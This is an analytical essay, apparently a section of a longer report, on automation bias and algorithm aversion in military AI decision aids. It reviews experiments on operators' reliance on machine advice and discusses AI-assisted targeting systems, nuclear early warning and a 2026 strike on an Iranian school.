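| Takes 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad | 6 | 14 | 20 |

A course that only made operators more sceptical would move them from the top row to the middle one, halving their automation bias but tripling their algorithm aversion. To reduce total errors, operators have to tell good advice from bad, which requires some evidence besides the advice itself. The table weights all errors equally. If following wrong advice could kill a planeload of passengers and rejecting right advice loses only a few seconds, the middle row may still be better than the top one.

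The table does not include errors of omission, because in those cases the aid gives no advice for the operator to accept or reject. Scepticism about alarms may not prevent these errors, since an operator can distrust every alarm and still never check the contacts that did not trigger one.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a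 human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

In some of the harder rounds the picture hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could check the advice. The researchers therefore looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds.

| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
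| Took wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Took wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The 3.9% and 9.0% come from dividing the errors by all the trials, including those where the algorithm was right and nobody could make this error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, views of AI, knowledge of AI and practice scores. The second pair is roughly double the first because about half of the advice was wrong. The higher figures are more useful to an operator who wants to know what happens when the machine is wrong.

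The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. The 236 cadets went through 1,180 easier rounds and received the algorithm's advice in about 44% of them, or some 520, which is almost exactly the total in the table. That total must therefore include trials in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted cadets as following the advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer appears to have been recorded as rejecting correct advice. This would explain why the cadets seem to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. If this reading of the counts is right, the 45% is not evidence of widespread algorithm aversion, and it does not show that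 the cadets' training had no effect on such aversion.

The difference in automation bias is better supported. It may be larger than it looks, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If those rates held in the easier rounds, then among people whose first answer was right, wrong advice misled about one in ten cadets and one in three members of the public. These estimates are rough because there was no time pressure during practice.

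Given the practice scores, the public's apparent bias may be a sensible response to not knowing the answer. Many of them scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and by the rule above, someone who is guessing should follow any adviser who does better than chance. Half of the advice was wrong, but nobody had told the participants that. The cadets' apparently good calibration may partly be skill at recognising wings and tails. The gap between the two groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, although five rounds measure a person's skill only crudely.

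Unlike the public, the cadets also responded to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. For the public the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group. Calibrated reliance requires giving more weight to a tested system, provided that the description is true. In this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because both advisers were wrong equally often.

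The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later. By then, chatbots had become an everyday tool for students, and many people had seen one make a confident mistake. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair, because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person has not learned much about AI since 2022. They also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the later date. The groups differed in other ways too, since the cadets were mostly men, all attended one American institution, and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. A civilian class tested in the same month would have made a better comparison. The study shows that these cadets were harder to mislead, but not that military training was the reason.

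### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then fall with a person's background in AI. They reasoned that people who know nothing about a technology tend to be wary of it, while beginners know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. Their results fit this pattern. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most.

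If the curve is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make wary operators overconfident. But the evidence for the curve's upper end is thin. The index of AI background combined a two-question quiz with people's own reports of their experience and familiarity with AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly, so a high score mostly meant that people said they had used AI and heard about it. The West Point study found no effect of AI background on whether people took wrong advice, but its model could only detect a steady rise or fall, so it might have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

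### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers tested labels of the kind that aided target recognition puts on a screen, and found no effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe the work in full. The same team discusses it more briefly in an article, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

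Eighty-one trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner who protects a patrol 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger approached or walked past the patrol and produced either a weapon (a rifle or a gun) or something harmless (a camera or a phone). The trainees had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear pictures. The labels made no difference, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested the other 27.

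| Labels on the clip | Correct decisions, clear clips | Correct decisions, blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The full report gives these percentages for one of its two series of clips, but they match its totals for the two series combined. None of the differences is statistically significant. In the blurred clips, the cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, surely by chance.

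The sample was big enough to reveal a large effect but not a modest one. Each row of the table covers about 216 decisions in the clear round and 108 in the blurred round, so the difference between two rows has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points in the clear round and 12 in the blurred one. (These margins treat every clip as a separate test, although each cadet saw twelve.) The results for the clear clips are therefore consistent with cadets doing anywhere from 5 points worse to 11 points better with correct labels than with incorrect ones. In the researchers' own model of one blurred series, 87% of decisions about a uniformed man with a rifle were correct with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not significant. An effect the size of the one on the West Point cadets, whom wrong advice misled in about 8% of cases, could easily have gone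 unnoticed here.

The finding is still interesting because the cadets needed help. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. In the model for uniformed men with wrong labels, the chance of a correct decision dropped from 94% with a rifle to 32% with the camera, and from 87% to 20% in the blurred clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the cadets hesitated to fire, and report that decisions were correct in 96% of cases where holding fire was right and in 69% where shooting was right. These figures fit the other results only if they mean that the cadets were right 96% of the time when they held fire and 69% of the time when they fired. On that reading, the cadets shot about 42% of the harmless people in the clear clips and 53% in the blurred ones. They remained very confident even when wrong.

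Dobos and colleagues suggest that the labels had so little effect because the cadets knew from the briefing that labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar machine. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. In this experiment they were right to, since half the labels were wrong and a gunner learns nothing from a label that is right half the time. With a good aid, the same reaction would deprive users of useful advice. If an aid is right 95% of the time, about 46% of its users would still encounter at least one mistake in their first 12 cases, and so have a reason to give up on it.

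The cadets' own accounts suggest that the labels mattered more when the picture was poor. In the clear round, when the labels were correct, 52% of answers were that the labels had no effect. In the blurred round, the most common answer was that correct labels had helped and incorrect ones had hurt. Either these effects were too small to detect with 27 people, or the cadets noticed the labels but made the same decisions they would have made without them.

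### A robot that disagreed at random

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes from people who had no way to check the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students who met a talking robot in a laboratory, either in person or on a screen, and one with 423 people online. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as an enemy or civilian site. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried, with no time limit for answering.

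After participants had answered and rated their confidence, the robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them. It disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of whether they were right. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody ever told them whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Students in the laboratory | Online participants |
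|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on killing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random disagreement from the machine lowered the students' accuracy by 18 percentage points and the online group's by 24. People were less likely to change their judgement if it had been right at first or if they felt confident in it. Students who kept their judgement had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Both the students and the online group were also more likely to change a judgement that a site held enemies than one that it held civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that wrong advice to kill may be less persuasive than wrong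 advice to hold fire.

One possible reason participants did not notice that the robot was useless is that they underestimated their own accuracy. They were right in 72% of trials, so a perfect adviser would have disagreed with them in only 28%, while the robot disagreed in 50%. But their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. If that means they thought they had roughly a 55% chance of being right, they would have expected even a perfect adviser to disagree in 45% of trials, and the robot's rate would have seemed normal.

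The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Since they believed the robot was better, it was reasonable to defer to it. Their mistake was to believe this with no evidence beyond the robot's manner and its claim to process images. In an operation, an aid with a smooth display and an unknown record would encourage the same mistake. The experiment was very different from any real military procedure, as its authors say, and the participants had no military training. It shows that people readily defer when they are unsure, but the size of the effect would probably differ among trained crews.

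### Where help paid off and where people refused it

A test of German soldiers shows what they would lose by ignoring a useful machine, which an experiment using only bad advice cannot show. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 29 of the 30 participants. Participants had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen could use a program that answered questions in plain language with references to its sources, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

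The group with the program averaged 18.2 points, and the other group averaged 11.5. The first group's probability estimates for various claims were also closer to those of seven experienced analysts, who had spent almost four hours on the same task. The gains were mainly on questions with short factual answers, and the study found no clear benefit on questions that required an argument.

Two of the questions were traps, and the program got both wrong because it always looked for a passage that might serve as an answer. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the correct answer was none. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated these mistakes, so the study measures how much the tool helped but not how much soldiers relied on its errors. The soldiers had to cite a source for every answer, which at least gave them a chance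 to notice when the source did not support it.

People seem less willing to take a machine's advice on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some were willing to use it for information but not for advice, and nobody reported following it blindly. However, these are self-reports, and people may not know what influenced them. Most people who gave way to the drone robot probably wouldn't have said they followed it blindly either.

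### Why the results differ

The three experiments that planted wrong advice differed in several ways at once, so a comparison between them can only suggest which differences mattered.

| | West Point | Australia | Drone robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Cadets, young public | Cadets | Students, online public |
| Time | 10 or 7 seconds | Clips of about 20 seconds | No limit on answering |
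| Could they check the advice? | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes, by looking | No |
| Warned that advice might be wrong? | Told if the adviser was still in testing | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of wrong advice | 8% of cadets and 18% of public misled | None detected | Most answers reversed |

The best explanation for these results is whether people could check the advice for themselves. The Australians could watch the stranger's hands for 20 seconds, and the labels hardly affected them. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and wrong advice misled a few of them. The drone operators could look only at a photograph without its mark, and most of them deferred to the machine. This also explains why warning the drone operators about mistakes had so little effect. They still couldn't tell when the machine was wrong, so the warning didn't help them decide what to do in a particular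 case.

Harder images probably work in the same way, by making people less sure of what they saw. The evidence here is better because it comes from comparisons within single experiments. The less confident drone operators gave way to the machine more often. The Australian cadets said that labels influenced them more in the blurred clips. American soldiers in the augmented-reality test relied more on the machine's estimate when a figure was far away. Relying on an aid in poor visibility makes sense only if the aid is still accurate. A gunner's classifier often uses the same camera as the gunner, so haze that lowers the operator's accuracy, p, also lowers the aid's accuracy, q. Operators may therefore want the aid's help most when it is of little use.

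Operators' self-confidence affects whether they follow an aid, separately from their skill. Horowitz and Kahn cite experiments by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people's self-confidence influenced whether they accepted an AI's advice more than any other factor. Some blamed themselves for a poor aid's mistakes and kept relying on it. The Australian cadets had the opposite problem, since they were sure of themselves even when shooting at a man who was carrying a camera.

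The results suggest, as expected, that training helps people resist wrong advice, since cadets in both countries resisted it and untrained people did not. But the untrained people also had harder tasks. Cadets and civilians did the same task only in the West Point study, where the two groups also differed in skill and were tested in different years.

High stakes do not explain the results well. The drone experiment did the most to make the stakes vivid, by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike before they began. If the thought of killing civilians made people rely on their own judgement, these participants should have followed the machine least, but they did not. Real stakes could have a different effect from imagined ones, and no ethical experiment can settle that. Time pressure does not explain the results either, since the group with unlimited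 time to answer followed the machine most.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Some remedies change how the machine presents its advice. Holbrook and colleagues compared a humanlike robot that talked and gestured with a plain device that displayed its verdict in a text box. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanlike robot and 65.1% with the plain one, a statistically reliable but small difference. For the student participants, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Removing an aid's face and voice is easy, but this evidence suggests it would do little to stop people deferring to the machine.

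Another idea is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by requiring a pause or showing advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues recommend such methods, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which they reduced misplaced trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt. Participants had to commit to an answer and rate their confidence before the robot responded, and most of them still changed their minds. Thinking first can help only people who have some information to reason from. It also takes time, and a gunner with eleven seconds has very little.

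Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is useful to the extent that the operator can test it. An officer can check "the aircraft is descending towards the ship" against the altitude reading, but "the pattern matches hostile behaviour" only restates the conclusion. Displays of the machine's uncertainty can also fail to work as intended, as they did in the augmented-reality test.

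An experiment on combat identification directly supports telling operators how reliable their aid is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants use an aid to decide whether to shoot at simulated soldiers. The aid identified friends by their transponders and labelled everyone else "unknown", including friends whose transponders had failed. The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told half of the participants the figure. Those participants matched their willingness to shoot more closely to the aid's reliability than those who had to work it out from experience.

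The West Point cadets' response to a description of testing is consistent with this. The remedy takes little effort and no time during an engagement, but it needs a figure that is accurate for the place and day. Because base rates differ, a figure measured on an exercise may mislead a crew on a quiet patrol. Without an accurate figure, operators have to learn from experience, but they seldom find out what a contact was.

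Making the aid more accurate reduces its mistakes but can also increase automation bias, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still be worth having. If an aid is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and operators accept 80% of its mistakes, they make 4 errors. If it is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and they accept half its mistakes, they make 10. But a crew that has lost the habit of checking will be more surprised by the 4 errors and slower to recognise them.

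Armed forces favour training as the remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The West Point comparison is encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to military training, and cadets differ from civilians in too many ways to isolate its effect. A fairer test would be simple to run. Half of a class would learn about an aid's typical failures and practise with it while it makes some, and then the whole class would do the same task. The test should count how often trainees accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, counting a rejection only when the trainee's first answer was wrong. It should also include contacts that the aid fails to flag. The West Point design could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

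Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues want the Australian forces to add exercises with AI aids to their courses, so that operators learn the systems' limits before depending on them. Such exercises could also correct the habit of dismissing an aid after one mistake, if trainees see enough cases to judge its overall record. They would help little when a crew is under orders to act on the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who approved those procedures are at fault, and an operator who obeys is not showing automation bias.

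## Time pressure imposed by the enemy and time pressure chosen by the force

Senior officers, as well as the enemy, affect how much time an operator has to check a machine's output. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have eleven seconds, and no order from headquarters can lengthen that. An analyst reviewing a building that a program has proposed for bombing may have only minutes because headquarters wants a certain number of targets by the evening. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call a shortage of time "inherent" if it comes from the situation and "induced" if it comes from pressure within the force. The ship's crew needs earlier warning or a better aid, whereas senior officers could give the analyst more time by agreeing to strike fewer targets or assigning more reviewers.

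Asking what happens if the force waits helps distinguish the two kinds of time pressure. A missile will hit the ship if the crew waits, whereas an analyst studying a building can wait until tomorrow because it will still be there. Some cases fall in between. An enemy commander who is about to leave a house sets a real deadline for a force that wants to kill him, but the force loses only an opportunity if it misses that deadline.

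Even when the enemy imposes the time pressure, the time available to respond depends partly on how the defender has prepared. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the drone went undetected during an exceptionally heavy air attack. Army investigators concluded that the force had made every effort to prevent losses. Soldiers from the post replied that US intelligence had shown the post was on an Iranian target list, and that the post had no fortification against such drones.

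### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. In that time the government under attack has to detect the launch, check that the warning is genuine and decide whether to respond. The major nuclear powers broadly agree that humans must make that decision, but they have not ruled out using AI to recognise launches or preparations for them, or to suggest a response. Supporters expect AI to process sensor data faster and with fewer mistakes, which would give leaders more time to decide.

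Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking the output of an automated warning system could use up the time it saves. Tests can show how often a system is right, but not whether it is right about the current signal. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, and they are often opaque, so an officer may not get a usable explanation of why the system reported a launch.

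Checking alarms is essential because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and a system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine.

AI gives leaders more time only if it saves more minutes in detection than officers spend on extra checking. If the system recognises a launch four minutes sooner, leaders gain three minutes when the extra checking takes one minute and lose two when it takes six. Amoroso and colleagues estimate neither the time saved nor the extra checking time, so they show that the gain is uncertain, not that there will be none. Officers presumably check alarms already, so only the additional checking counts against AI. If they would compare any alarm with an independent sensor anyway, a faster first alarm could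 still help.

A false alarm could also distort the legal judgement. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found the use of nuclear weapons generally contrary to the law of armed conflict, but did not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the point. A leader who believed a false report of a massive attack would think this extreme case had arrived. Lawyers still debate whether such an honest mistake can justify using force.

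### How a target reaches the list

A target nomination system handles only part of the "kill chain", the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The table combines Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's review in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) with the Los Angeles Times' account of American practice in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though the details differ between forces.

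| Step | What software may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Merge video, satellite images, intercepted calls and location data | Choose where to look |
| Detect | Mark objects in images, or score people by their behaviour | Label the examples it learns from |
| Identify | Link the object or person to an entry in an intelligence database | Write and update the entry |
| Nominate | Rank the candidates and suggest weapons | Set the aims of the operation |
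| Review | Display the evidence | Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders check and approve |
| Strike | Send coordinates to the unit | Launch the weapon |

People take part at every step, but they normally check a proposed target only at the review, after the software has influenced which candidates the reviewers see. The reviewers may also treat the database entry as fact, although it is another person's judgement, perhaps several years old. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting work, so most of the human judgement comes before a commander looks at anything.

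In an older American program, Skynet, the National Security Agency collected records of calls and movements from Pakistan's mobile phone network and used machine learning to look for couriers who carried messages for terrorist groups. The program gave everyone a score, and the scores informed drone strikes, although they were probably only one part of the evidence. Searching a whole population this way runs into the base-rate problem. If one person in 100,000 is a courier and the program wrongly gives a high score to one in 1,000 of the others, it will pick out about 100 innocent people for every courier.

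### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army used several such programs in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts staff when a marked person has gone home. Most of what outsiders know about their use comes from two investigations published in 2023 and 2024 by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied largely on unnamed insiders.

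According to the investigations summarised by Amoroso and colleagues, automation raised the supply of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, about a 730-fold increase. The team of specialists who had to approve or reject each proposed target felt pressure to keep up with the machine. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the team by how many targets it produced. Another source, speaking about Lavender, said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the marked person was male.

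The same reporting put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, with the errors including people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be mistakes. If 95 of those 100 were men, checking that each person was male would remove only five mistakes.

The army denied this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since tired officers under pressure may skip a proper examination that a directive requires. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one person and may not be typical of the whole army. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who could not verify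 the reports independently, warn against firm statements about what each system did at which stage. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, nevertheless presents approval within seconds in Gaza as an established fact.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel failed to take the precautions legally required before an attack. They also argue that using a system with a known 10% error rate means accepting that it will almost certainly lead to hitting people who are not lawful targets. The point about precautions is convincing if the 20-second reviews were common. The argument from the error rate alone is incomplete, because every way of choosing targets produces mistakes, and nobody has published the rate for Israeli analysts working without the software. A 10% error rate before review would also be much less serious if the reviewers caught most of the mistakes.

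### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers each work one 12-hour shift. Together they have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. This assumes that reviewers take no time for meals or meetings and that only one person looks at each target. If two people must examine every target separately, each has 3.6 minutes per target.

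| Time for each review | Reviewers needed for 1,000 nominations a day | Nominations that ten reviewers can handle in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 21,600 |
| 7.2 minutes | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 42 | 240 |
| 2 hours | 167 | 60 |

By the same calculation, ten reviewers would have 72 minutes per target at the reported rate, which +972 put at 100 targets a day. Nobody would have to decide in seconds at that volume. If reviews were that short, the cause must have been a small staff, a much longer list or superiors who rewarded quick approval.

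At 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the average gap between strikes is about 86 seconds. An opinion essay on the defence website War on the Rocks gives this figure as the time available for each decision, but that would be true only if one person made all the decisions, one after another, around the clock. In the example above, an average of five of the ten reviewers are on duty at any moment, which again gives each of them 7.2 minutes per decision (5 × 86.4 seconds). Staff may also have chosen and reviewed many of the targets weeks before the first strike.

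Reviewers can divide their time unequally, for example by spending one minute on each of 900 straightforward nominations and 63 minutes on each of the other 100. But somebody has to pick out the doubtful nominations first, and a school that the database wrongly lists as a naval barracks may look straightforward.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with software. Within months, the software was supporting operations against the Islamic State. By 2019 American drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East, and one analyst watching 2,000 hours a year would need more than 2,000 years to see it all. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018.

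The current Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, merges more than 150 kinds of data and helps with planning and command. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run the project, has claimed that its models detect, classify and track objects at least as well as humans. Even if they do, recognising a building in a picture is easier than working out what people use it for.

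The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States alone hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the two countries claimed 4,000 in four days. Hehir notes that this was more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State. Officials quoted anonymously in the Los Angeles Times said that staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

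War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets in this war. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, confirms only that the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran. It remains unclear which steps Claude performed. A model that summarises documents for an analyst has much less influence on a strike than one that ranks targets.

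### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

The Pentagon has published no findings. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, under a general from outside the command that ran the war (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Around the same time, the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found that US Central Command derived the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible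 for Iran school attack* (2026) relays this and adds that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the United States had still not done so publicly in September.

By then, officials said, the full report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The government had still not officially stated the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

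A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission found no sign of military use of the building, and concluded that the missiles hit the building the force had aimed at. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the US government rejects the findings.

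The mission says the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The American officials instead describe an old record that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both could be true, but they would point to different mistakes. A report of a commander's whereabouts goes out of date within hours, which might explain some haste, whereas the record had been wrong for about a decade.

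Nobody has made a final count of the dead. In March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168", including teachers and other staff (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). ARY News reports 168 students and 14 teachers, a total of 182, so some of the disagreement may come from counting the staff twice. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165, and the Los Angeles Times more than 150, at least 123 of them children. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission counted at least 178 dead in Minab and a second town, Lamerd. Of these, 22 died in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. Hehir's figure of nearly 200 is the highest.

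Almost everything known about the role of AI comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters about the Pentagon's investigation. They say that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. According to the officials, some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why those people expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software failed.

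If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. Staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although the system was apparently not meant to check it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found some anomalies.

Nobody has established that an AI model classified the school as a military site, and accounts of the old record suggest that people had done so years earlier. It is also unknown how much Maven's ranking contributed to the choice, or whether Claude handled the record at all. A slower process might not have helped. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so even a reviewer with hours to spend could have missed the note. A recent satellite image would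 have been more useful, and a reviewer might have had time to look at one in seven minutes.

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed Minab, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The Los Angeles Times notes that a review might not have exposed the mistake.

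### The argument about speed

Supporters of a faster pace argue first that it can reduce their own side's losses. The planners of the first day wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and an enemy that has lost its missiles and drones cannot use them. They hoped to prevent losses like the deaths of six soldiers in a drone attack in Kuwait. A mobile launcher or a commander may also be gone before a slow review ends. And if rivals use AI to speed up their attacks, a force that keeps to its old pace may lose.

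They also expect software to free staff for checking, because an aid that prepares a list in minutes leaves hours for people to study it. Software could do some of the checking too. The Straits Times mentions experts who would like software to compare the list with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human. War on the Rocks suggests an AI "red team" that raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. Such checks are attractive because the mistake in Minab looks like one that a computer could have flagged.

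But saved time goes into checking targets only if commanders use it that way. Before the attack on Iran, work on target lists went from taking hours to taking minutes, while the force wanted more targets and had fewer people working to protect civilians. The force evidently used the saved time to increase its pace. The argument that delay causes losses is also weak for any single fixed building. Taking the school off the list for an hour to check it would have left about 999 other targets for the first day.

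A fast campaign also gives a force less chance to learn from its mistakes. If 1% of 1,000 database entries are wrong, a force that strikes every entry will hit ten wrong targets. If it spreads the strikes over ten days, it may discover the first mistake early and recheck the remaining entries, but if it finishes in one day, it will not learn of the mistake until all the missiles have landed.

Amoroso and colleagues add that haste makes people defer to the machine. The reviewer has a ready-made list but must work to find reasons for rejecting an item. An officer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, but one who approves a bad target can blame the software. The experiments on reliance only partly support this, since the volunteers who deferred to the drone robot had unlimited time but no means of checking it. Haste probably does harm by preventing checks that people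 could otherwise make.

Hehir also objects to the scale of fast campaigns. The law requires a force to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, so 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. It may also be hard to trace what went wrong. When asked about civilians killed in strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

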